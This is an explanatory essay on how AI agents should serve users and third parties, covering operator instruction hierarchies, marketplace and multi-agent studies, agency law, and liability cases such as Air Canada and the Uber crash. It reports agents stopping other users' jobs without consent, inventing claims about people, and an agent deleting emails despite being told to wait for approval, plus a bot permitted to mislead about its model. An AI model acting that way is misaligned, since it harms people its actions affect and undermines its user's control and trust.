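OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. *Root* rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. *System* rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. *Developer* instructions, from the businesses that build on OpenAI's models. (OpenAI calls these businesses developers; here they are operators.)
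4. *User* instructions.
5. *Guidelines*, which are defaults that users or operators can override even by implication.

Web pages, files and other agents' messages have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them. OpenAI adopted this ranking in September 2025. It has revised the document since, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the ranking.

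*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026 version) also gives the most trust to the developer, then operators, then users. Anthropic describes this as a rough order, not a strict hierarchy, since an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions deserves less trust and users have some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should treat an operator much as a new employee treats a reasonably trusted manager, and follow an odd instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. Anthropic's example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather. A sensible employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays.

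Both documents let operators restrict an agent a great deal. OpenAI's examples are a shop assistant that steers customers away from competitors' products, a recipe app that won't discuss sport, and a mathematics tutor that gives a pupil hints even when the pupil demands the answer. The tutor example shows why ranking the operator above the user can be good for the user, since the tutor would be worse if a pupil could turn off the hints just by asking.

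The two companies differ most over honesty. OpenAI's rule against lying is a default at the user level, so an operator can explicitly override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. A user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, and the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. Anthropic also lets an operator give Claude another name and keep the underlying model secret, but Claude may only decline to answer, not deny being Claude.

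Under Anthropic's general principle, operators may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk and not claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. It may not manipulate them with false urgency or threats, or help with clearly illegal acts against them, such as unauthorised data collection. It may refuse without giving its reasons, but it may not quietly do a worse job and pass it off as its best. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, calls this a good rule for people too.

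OpenAI's firmest protections are its root rules. An agent must stay within the scope it agreed with the user, including what it may spend and when it must stop, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. It must also keep side effects small, protect private data and not encourage self-harm. The scope rule has a gap, because either the user or the operator may approve a wider scope.

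Suppose the airline tells its assistant to recommend the refundable fare to everyone. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers as a goal, but the ban doesn't cover an airline that has told its assistant to sell. Anthropic's text would probably also allow the recommendation, as long as the assistant didn't invent a shortage of seats or pretend that the traveller was likely to cancel. Under OpenAI's rules, the model wouldn't make up such things by default, but an explicit order from the airline could change that. OpenAI would then have to rely on its separate usage policies, which let it act against an operator's account for some kinds of deception.

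OpenAI defends the freedom it gives operators partly on the grounds that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. This argument is reasonable for restrictions that users notice, such as a recipe app's refusal to talk about sport. It is much weaker for the traveller who overpays by $37, because customers who can't see what an agent did won't know to leave a bad one. In such cases a fixed protection protects users better than competition does. Whether the law should impose a duty of loyalty depends on the kind of relationship the agent has with its user.

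### When sellers exploit the agent

Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as the documents require, so the rankings are evidence of what the companies intend. Experiments with simulated markets give some idea of what happens when a seller has something to gain.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which agents acting for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' own agents and pay for what they choose. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew.

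In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues sent shopping agents into a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's price, rating, reviews and position on the page, and whether it had a "sponsored" label or the shop's endorsement. The agents were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored. But they favoured products in the top row and products with the shop's endorsement, both of which a shop controls. When a second agent made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the buying agents, the product gained substantial market share.

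Nobody instructed the buyer's agent to favour a seller in either experiment. Its own habits led it to do so, which harmed the user whether or not the agent was loyal. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may have different habits, but sellers will have the same reason to look for them. The result for sponsored labels also shows why disclosure matters, since an agent can discount a paid placement only if it can tell that somebody paid for it. An operator that puts a sponsor's product into the agent's own instructions does not have to attach a label.

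### The reckless driver

So far the user has been the one at risk. Now suppose a driver likes to overtake on blind bends, and his car's agent has learned to drive as he does. Overtaking saves him time worth 1 unit of utility, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that would lose him 20,000 units. The expected utility of overtaking is $1 - 2 = -1$. But the driver is reckless and gives the crash only a quarter of its proper weight, so he values overtaking at $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. The agent has adopted his attitude to risk, so it overtakes.

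It is at least arguable that this agent is aligned with him. He has control, he knows what the car will do, and the car does what he himself would choose. Someone who measures benefit by ordinary expected utility will disagree, since the car loses him 1 on average each time. Nobody could think that it is aligned with the people coming the other way. If the crash would also cost them 20,000, each overtaking imposes an expected loss of 2 on them, and they get none of the time saved. Let $\lambda$ be the weight that the agent gives to strangers, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as their loss would count at full weight. It will overtake if

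$$0.5 - 2\lambda > 0,$$

that is, if $\lambda$ is below 0.25. Some concern for other people is therefore not enough. A car that gave strangers a fifth of full weight would still pull out.

Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agents with reckless attitudes to risk could pose significant threats, whether the recklessness comes from users or from poor design, and that nobody may be answerable for the harm. The danger grows with the number of agents. If a million self-driving cars each made one manoeuvre a day with a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash, about a hundred of them would crash every day. This is one reason a developer might limit the risk attitudes that users can choose.

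Existing rules protect strangers from serious harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out hard boundaries that neither users nor operators can override, including one against helping a user with a bomb. The harder cases involve agents that behave well individually but can cause harm as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents working towards a common goal, which they call AI organisations, in simulated consulting and software firms. The teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned, and could carry out unethical or illegal tasks even though developers had trained each member for alignment.

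### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

Third parties increasingly have agents of their own. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and ran them with up to five leading models. In each scenario they compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that served all the users, with a team of agents that each served one user and could message one another. The scenarios were difficult because the requests competed, not because any single request was beyond the models' abilities.

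In one setting, researchers with jobs of differing importance shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all of them. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a software release, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for everyone. In a third, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, which could see them only by moving somebody else's appointment. The table gives results for two models. The clinic's figures come from scenarios where the facts about each patient arrived over several calls.

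| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best achievable value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of best achievable value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
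| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

The fourth setting is closest to everyday life. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people asked their personal assistants to arrange a shared meal or trip, and one person in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did, and it also did better when the request concerned someone's safety.

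The person's own agent was rarely to blame. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But agents often checked out before receiving their messages, so that agent had the request in front of it when it checked out in only 47% to 67% of these runs. A user with a faithful agent can therefore still go without dinner until nine because someone else's agent ordered before it received the request. Agents also made changes that went against the request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. More than half of the runs with the two Claude models contained an invented claim about a person, according to Opus 5, which is one of the two models and whose judgements nobody checked against human opinion.

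In the computing setting, agents in large teams mostly did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models overstepped instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group's total can therefore rise even when one user's agent harms another user, and a higher total is little help to a researcher whose job was stopped overnight.

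Separate agents can do better at this with different instructions or software. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For shared meals and trips, they changed the booking software so that an agent couldn't check out with unread messages. When they reran cases in which the teams had failed, the Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the change. Giving one agent sole charge of the checkout made almost no difference.

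The comparison somewhat favors the coordinator. The experimenters had decided how much each job was worth, and the simulated users described their deadlines honestly. In a real office, the coordinator's many principals would each exaggerate, and someone would have to decide whose work came first. People may also refuse to share an agent with strangers, or with the other side of a negotiation. If they use separate agents instead, shared procedures can recover much of what those agents lose.

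### Part of user alignment or a limit on it?

On one view, the definition of user alignment should include protection for other people. Most drivers don't want their cars to kill anyone, and a driver whose car did so would be unlikely to say it had served him well. If an agent should serve a person's considered values, it should also serve their concern for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard of a good assistant likewise includes respect for other people. Users also have a self-interested reason to want this protection, because everyone is a third party to everyone else's agent. A person who wants to eat at six has reason to prefer that agents read their messages, even if this causes an occasional delay.

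The other view treats these protections as separate constraints on what an agent may do for its user. Its best argument is that if the limit on overtaking came from the driver's own interests and values, it would disappear when he really doesn't care about other people, which is when other drivers most need it. The two kinds of limit also differ in who can waive them. A driver can switch off a warning that protects only himself, but he can't consent to a crash on behalf of the family in the oncoming car.

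OpenAI's rules have roughly this second structure. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal. The model should keep that goal in mind when it interprets the rules, but it should never act directly to benefit humanity unless somebody instructs it to. The rules that protect other people are mostly prohibitions. This helps users, because an agent that weighed everyone's good in every decision might refuse to book a holiday flight over the emissions.

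Supporters of the first view can answer the point about the careless driver by making the limits a fixed condition, so that no agent counts as aligned with its user if it endangers others, whatever that user wants. Both sides would then want the same car but would describe the reckless one differently. The description matters because, if harm to strangers lowers an agent's score for user alignment, a developer can make its cars safer for pedestrians but worse for their drivers and report no change. Separate scores show both changes, as well as the conflict between the driver and everyone else on the road. Answering LaCroix's question of who a system is aligned *for* requires the same separation. The driver's own concern for other people, if he has any, is still one of the interests his agent should serve.

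Separate constraints work less well for small harms. Whoever books the last table leaves the next person without one, and no sensible rule could forbid that. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests, which is about what people expect of a decent human negotiator. Anthropic's guidance is less helpful for an agent that reserves forty seats to be sure of two, since the agent can do this without lying to anyone. A ticket site that limits how many seats each customer can hold would better protect the other people in the queue.

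## Is the agent the user's representative or the user's tool?

An agent might reserve forty seats in its user's name to be sure of getting two. If the box office complains, the user can truthfully reply that they wanted only two. Whether anyone should accept that reply depends partly on whether the agent is a tool that did something unexpected or a representative whose conduct counts as the user's own.

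Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between a tool and a representative. A *tool* is anything that somebody uses to bring about a result. A *representative* also communicates a person's views and interests, and other people take the representative to be acting in that person's stead. Representatives therefore have a duty to act as the person would, which tools do not have. On this view, attorneys and personal assistants are representatives, while doctors and travel agents are not. If a personal assistant haggles rudely over a hotel bill, the hotel will probably think less of the employer, whereas nobody concludes that a patient is bold because a surgeon recommends a bold operation.

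Financial advisers are harder to place. They may buy funds in a client's name, but hardly anyone reads a portfolio as a message from its owner, so they are mostly on the tool side. But they keep some independence. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help.

A representative has to be faithful to the person they represent mainly in the things that others will hold that person to. For example, people hire lawyers partly because lawyers argue better than they do, so paying a lawyer to speak exactly as the client would is a waste of money. But the client still needs the lawyer to be faithful about what to admit, what to demand and what settlement to accept.

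### An agent that writes in its user's name

Clatterbuck and colleagues test the distinction on an assistant that sends email and arranges meetings for its user, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. They argue that the assistant represents the user badly if it takes very different risks than the user would.

Suppose Dana, a translator, promises a delivery date only when she is almost certain to meet it. A client offers $1,000 for a document by Friday, with $500 off if it is late. Dana's agent estimates that she has a 70% chance of finishing by Friday. It also estimates that 80% of such clients would accept the same price for delivery on Monday, which Dana can certainly manage. Promising Friday is worth $1{,}000 - 0.3 \times 500 = \$850$ on average, and offering Monday is worth $0.8 \times 1{,}000 = \$800$, so the agent promises Friday.

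The agent has done well as a tool for earning money, since it has made Dana $50 more on average, but it has failed as her representative. The client believes that Dana's dates are safe and books a printer for Friday afternoon, but Dana was never that confident in them. If this happens a few times, clients will trust her word less, and the agent hasn't included that loss in its calculations.

Signing the email "Dana's AI assistant" would help, because the client would know that Dana hadn't chosen the words and might ask how sure the date was. But it wouldn't release Dana from the promise. The client would still expect the document on Friday and complain to her if it didn't arrive.

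The same agent is only a tool when it sorts Dana's invoices or looks up a technical term, because nobody outside sees it. The distinction therefore applies better to single actions than to whole products. An agent can use any method to find the cheapest dictionary, but it needs to know Dana fairly well before it commits her to a date. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that this may require *calibration*, in which the developer fits the agent to the particular user, so that the agent is cautious because she is, not by coincidence.

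### What the law asks of human agents

Human agents have posed similar problems for centuries. In the common law, agency is a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a lease. In return the agent has duties, which for someone sent to rent a flat would look like this:

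- *Authority*: the agent may use only the powers that the principal has granted, so they may not buy the flat.
- *Obedience*: the agent must follow lawful instructions, including a limit on the rent that they think is too low.
- *Care*: the agent must be as competent and diligent as agents normally are in such work, and more so if they have special skills.
- *Loyalty*: the agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not take a secret commission from the landlord.
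- *Disclosure*: the agent must pass on facts that matter to the principal, such as the damp in the bedroom.

The law also protects the people an agent deals with. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasises that the rules for these third parties depend largely on what they know about the relationship between principal and agent. If a principal has given a landlord good reason to think the agent may sign, the signature can bind the principal even if the agent had no permission. If Dana has let her agent agree delivery dates for months, she has a weak case for disowning this one.

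A user could have a claim to loyalty even from an agent that never speaks for them, because the legal line differs from the one between tools and representatives. For example, a travel agent who books on a client's behalf may owe that client loyalty, even though nobody mistakes the travel agent's choices for the client's.

### Should AI agents have fiduciary duties?

A *fiduciary* manages another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that companies that develop and operate AI agents for consumers be fiduciaries, especially in areas such as finance and health care. The companies would have to serve the user's best interests within the scope of the delegated task and disclose any conflicts of interest.

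Their main argument is that telling users about conflicts of interest isn't enough. Disclosure helps only users who have the time and skill to judge it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Users may also never see the options an agent rejected. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, launched in May 2026, draws on a customer's full shopping history to recommend products. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that customers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's own products against others. This shows that Amazon has an incentive and an opportunity to steer customers, but not that it does so.

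*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds a similar problem in the hidden instructions that operators give to a model. Agency law expects the benefits of an agent's work to go to the principal, so a secret instruction that conflicts with the user's request may breach the duty of loyalty. A likely example is the airline that tells its assistant to recommend the more expensive refundable fare. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, points out that an agent with no interests of its own may still work against its user, for example by passing confidential information to a company that wants it for marketing or to train new models.

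The obvious objection is that a duty needs someone who can bear it. A court can't fine a model that owns nothing, and a model has no licence or reputation to protect. In the Notre Dame Law Review version of the paper, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, considers AI systems that would manage companies and treats legal personhood as a precondition for that arrangement.

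Some scholars try to separate legal duties from legal personhood. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews a proposal for "law-following" AI, which would refuse illegal orders even from its principal. Such a system would be a legal actor, capable of having duties, without being a legal person. The proposal is meant to prevent "AI henchmen", which break the law for their masters. It gives developers a clear standard, but if the system breaks the law anyway, someone else must still compensate the victim.

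Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid the objection by placing the duty on companies, which have money and can change how their agents behave. But existing law makes this difficult. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law does not adequately deal with developers, who keep influencing an agent after a user starts giving it orders. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Lee would rework existing duties, including loyalty, to cover developers.

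A duty of loyalty can also create conflicts. A company with millions of users can't put each of them first when two users' agents try to book the last table at a restaurant. *AI Agents and the Law* suggests that the law is the only limit on loyalty. If so, a developer may breach its duty by stopping an agent from writing a cruel but legal letter. And a duty to serve a user's best interests can conflict with a duty to obey the user. If Ana tells her agent to cancel her health insurance, obeying her may be against her best interests.

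These difficulties favour a narrower duty than the one Genasci Smith and colleagues propose. A rule against companies secretly profiting at a user's expense would cover the airline's fare and Amazon's recommendations. It would not require a company to take sides between its customers or overrule them for their own good.

### The responsibility gap

Loyalty protects users from their agents. When an agent harms somebody else, a different problem arises, because there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives the best-known argument for one. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, with no targeting error and no fault in its orders. In general terms, the argument runs:

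1. When an autonomous machine does something seriously wrong, somebody must be responsible.
2. The only candidates are the people who made the machine, the person who sent it out, and the machine itself.
3. Makers who took due care are not responsible, because an autonomous machine learns from experience and can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
4. The person who sent it out is not responsible, because their orders influence what it does but don't determine it.
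5. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be punished, and only something that can be punished can be responsible.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible, although somebody must be.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but don't understand enough to deserve punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for every killing. That requirement is much less plausible for a late translation, since most people accept that small things sometimes go wrong through nobody's fault. Sparrow also limits the argument to machines with considerable autonomy, and regards the weapons of 2007 as more like long-range artillery, for which the officer who gives the order remains responsible.

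Steps 3 and 4 are the weakest. Nyholm (2017) observes in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who knowingly switches on a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does, even though they couldn't predict it. Unpredictability could excuse them only if the device were acting on its own in some stronger sense, and Nyholm denies that today's machines do. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but it doesn't choose where to go, and somebody can always stop it or change its software. It also can't defend its conduct or respond to criticism.

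Nyholm therefore treats the car and the people around it as acting together. He compares them to a child and an adult who rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he planned the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the same case to distinguish degrees of responsibility. A child who thinks the robbery is a game intends to take part, and an older child may also know that the aim is money. Only someone who understands why stealing is wrong is fully accountable, and Clatterbuck and colleagues don't expect AI agents to reach that stage soon.

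To find the accountable people behind a machine, Nyholm suggests asking:

- Who is supervising it?
- Who can start it, take over from it or stop it?
- Whose preferences does it follow?
- Who is best placed to watch what it does?
- Who understands, at least broadly, how it works?

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, objects that a person and a machine don't act together in this way. When two people go for a walk together, each intends that *they* walk. But a car can take its passenger home without intending that the two of them drive home, so the passenger is using it, much as the police use a dog. Trainers must prepare the dog properly and warn buyers of the dangers, and handlers must protect bystanders. If everyone did what they should and the remaining risk was small, a bite is an accident, and the lack of anyone to blame is not a gap in responsibility.

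Nyholm sees the machine as a junior partner and Köhler sees it as an instrument, but both hold the same people responsible when something goes wrong. A user therefore can't escape responsibility by calling an agent a tool or a representative.

Neither account closes every responsibility gap. Nyholm accepts that there could be real gaps if people lost control of a machine altogether. De Jong's *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) finds them in more ordinary cases, where several people are involved but are not obviously working together. Consumer agents fit that description, since the user, the operator and the developer may never have communicated. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that responsibility becomes still harder to trace when agents trigger one another's behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of large numbers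 of agents with no responsible person or company behind them, in which case Nyholm's questions would have no answer.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Courts have to decide cases about AI agents even while philosophers disagree. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over what a chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied within a week of the first purchase, and was still asking for the money three months later.

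Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, in Canadian dollars. (Two slips of $10 in the tribunal's sums both went against Moffatt, who should have received $670.88.)

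In effect, the tribunal classed the chatbot as a tool but still held the airline responsible for what the chatbot said, as it would if an employee had said it. Moffatt's claim succeeded partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast the case with a car dealer's chatbot that a user tricked into offering a new Chevrolet for $1. The dealer didn't have to honour that offer, which nobody could have taken seriously.

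The ruling is narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and rests on the airline's carelessness, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it cited. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a disclaimer would probably have protected the airline, though it would have somewhat reduced customers' trust. Dana's position also differs from the airline's, because she didn't build her agent and may have no way to test it. But her client relied on the Friday deadline just as reasonably as Moffatt relied on the 90 days.

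### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down towards her phone. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer just before the car hit Herzberg.

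The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing failings by Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and no adequate protection against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Fortune (2019) reported, but recommended further investigation of Vasquez. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*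 (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

The answers to Nyholm's questions support the lawyer, because they point to both Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez was supervising the car, could stop it and had the best view of the road. But the car drove as Uber wanted, and Uber understood the software and had decided what to leave to her. The prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In a similar Californian case, NHPR reports that a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people faced charges of vehicular manslaughter in 2022.

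### When can a user own an action?

Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that alignment is part of what makes an agent's action the user's own. If an assistant arranges a dinner meeting well, the user will feel they deserve some of the credit. If it sends an email full of slurs that the user would never have written, they will justifiably deny responsibility. An agent that takes risks its user would not take can alienate the user in the same way. Dana might think, correctly, that she would never have made the Friday promise.

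To own what an agent does, a user must be able to recognise the action as theirs and must also have a real chance to supervise the agent, either at the time or by setting limits beforehand. Suppose the agent turns down a job at three in the morning, in exactly Dana's style and for reasons she often gives. She recognises the decision as hers, but she might have made an exception for this client and had no chance to do so.

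Many users have that chance only in theory. Someone who spends ten minutes an evening checking sixty sent emails has ten seconds for each. Vasquez's car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on the second loop of a set route, when she needed to react within seconds. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) finds that users often struggle to notice when agents depart from their expectations. A developer that makes users approve everything can therefore make them responsible for what the agent does without giving them the means to supervise it.

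Supervision also fails if the agent ignores it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent, built on the open-source system OpenClaw, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. In February 2026 she reported that it had deleted them anyway. The agent had disobeyed a clear order and done something she would not have chosen, so for the purposes of alignment the deletions were not her actions, though she might still owe an apology to a colleague whose message was lost.

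Users can therefore be responsible to other people for actions that aren't their own. Air Canada had to pay for a promise that contradicted its own policy, and Dana may have to give her client the $500 discount for a deadline she would never have set. Such cases are rarer with an aligned agent, because it more often does what its user would have done.

### What lawmakers have done since

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe its most direct attempt, the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner proposed it in June 2026, and it was still a discussion draft in August. It would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, and would bar their agents from benefiting the provider's side in ways that harm the user. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law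 on AI in 2024, but in May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that mainly requires transparency.

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned false advertising, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims for its "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues think the agency might also be able to use its power over unfair practices against agents that favour their own company's products, though it hasn't yet made clear how it will treat them. They also find that the European Union's AI Act may miss an agent that quietly picks whichever product earns its operator a commission, because the Act sorts systems by their intended use.

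It is unclear whether people have a right to act through an agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls this the delegation gap: the law gives account holders certain rights over their accounts, but it hasn't settled whether they may choose an automated agent to exercise those rights. For example, Dana's bank might refuse to let her agent log in even if she has authorised it and accepts responsibility for every payment it makes.

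## What is an attitude to risk, and why does it matter to people?

Dana could accept every figure in her agent's calculation and still refuse to promise the translation for Friday, because she puts more weight on avoiding a late delivery than averaging the outcomes would.

Clatterbuck and colleagues show how much an average can leave out with three bets, measured in units of utility:

- A coin toss wins 10 or loses 1.
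- A coin toss wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001.
- One ticket in a million wins 5,499,999, and every other ticket loses 1.

Each bet has an expected utility of 4.5, so someone who cared only about expected utility would be equally happy with any of them. Hardly anyone is like that, but people may dislike different things about an uncertain bet. Some object to not knowing the odds, so they might accept a coin toss but avoid an airline with no punctuality record. Others ignore tiny chances and would see the lottery ticket as a loss of 1. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on people who, like Kate and Dana, care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about getting the best ones.

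### Two reasons to take the sure thing

Suppose Kate finds a guaranteed $25 exactly as good as a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The $25 is her *certainty equivalent* for the toss, and it is half the average payoff of $50. This may be because she gets less out of each extra dollar. If the utility of a sum is its square root, $100 has a utility of 10, so the toss has an average utility of 5, the same as a guaranteed $25. Or she may value every dollar equally but give a 50% chance of winning a weight of only 25%.

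Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, point out that economic models often combine these two explanations in one number, although they are conceptually distinct. Telling them apart takes a second, different gamble. If the toss pays $400 or $100, it is worth $225 to Kate under the square-root explanation and $175 under the other (the sure $100 plus a quarter of the other $300). An agent that learned the wrong explanation from her first answer would misjudge the second gamble's value to her by $50.

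### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that cast further doubt on the idea that caution depends only on how much people value money. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
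| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B, because they don't want to risk losing a sure million, but prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% seem almost the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If people maximise expected utility, preferring A to B means that

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

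Preferring D to C means that

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

These two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. However many questions an agent asks someone about how much they value money, it will find no utilities that fit both choices.

Clatterbuck and colleagues write that most people choose this way, but "many" would be safer. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the finding is fragile. In a well-known 1989 experiment with imaginary millions, 43.6% of people showed the Allais pattern, 6.8% showed the reverse, and 49.6% made choices consistent with expected utility. The pattern is rarer when the prizes are small. In a Dutch study included in the reanalysis, 33.9% of a representative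 sample showed it with imaginary millions, but only 18.5% did with real prizes of up to about $28. Across all the experiments with real prizes, the reverse pattern was slightly more common. The Allais pattern may therefore matter little when an agent makes a small purchase, such as lunch, and more when it manages a pension.

Some of these violations may also be mistakes. Economists have examined this possibility most closely for a related pattern, the *common ratio effect*. In this pattern, someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which should not change the preference of someone who maximises expected utility. But dividing them also brings the options closer in expected utility, so a careless error is more likely to reverse the choice.

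In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value such gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method is biased. They propose counting an effect only when more than half of the choices favour the sure payment in the first pair and more than half favour the gamble in the second. By that stricter test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse, but in the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appear 10% of the time. The effect probably isn't just noise, but it depends heavily on which sums and probabilities the experimenter picks.

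### Giving less weight to the better outcomes

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that allows for such preferences. Buchak's example is a man choosing between a dull, stable job, worth 4 to him, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6, and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, which he can work out by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement. He is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of another 1:

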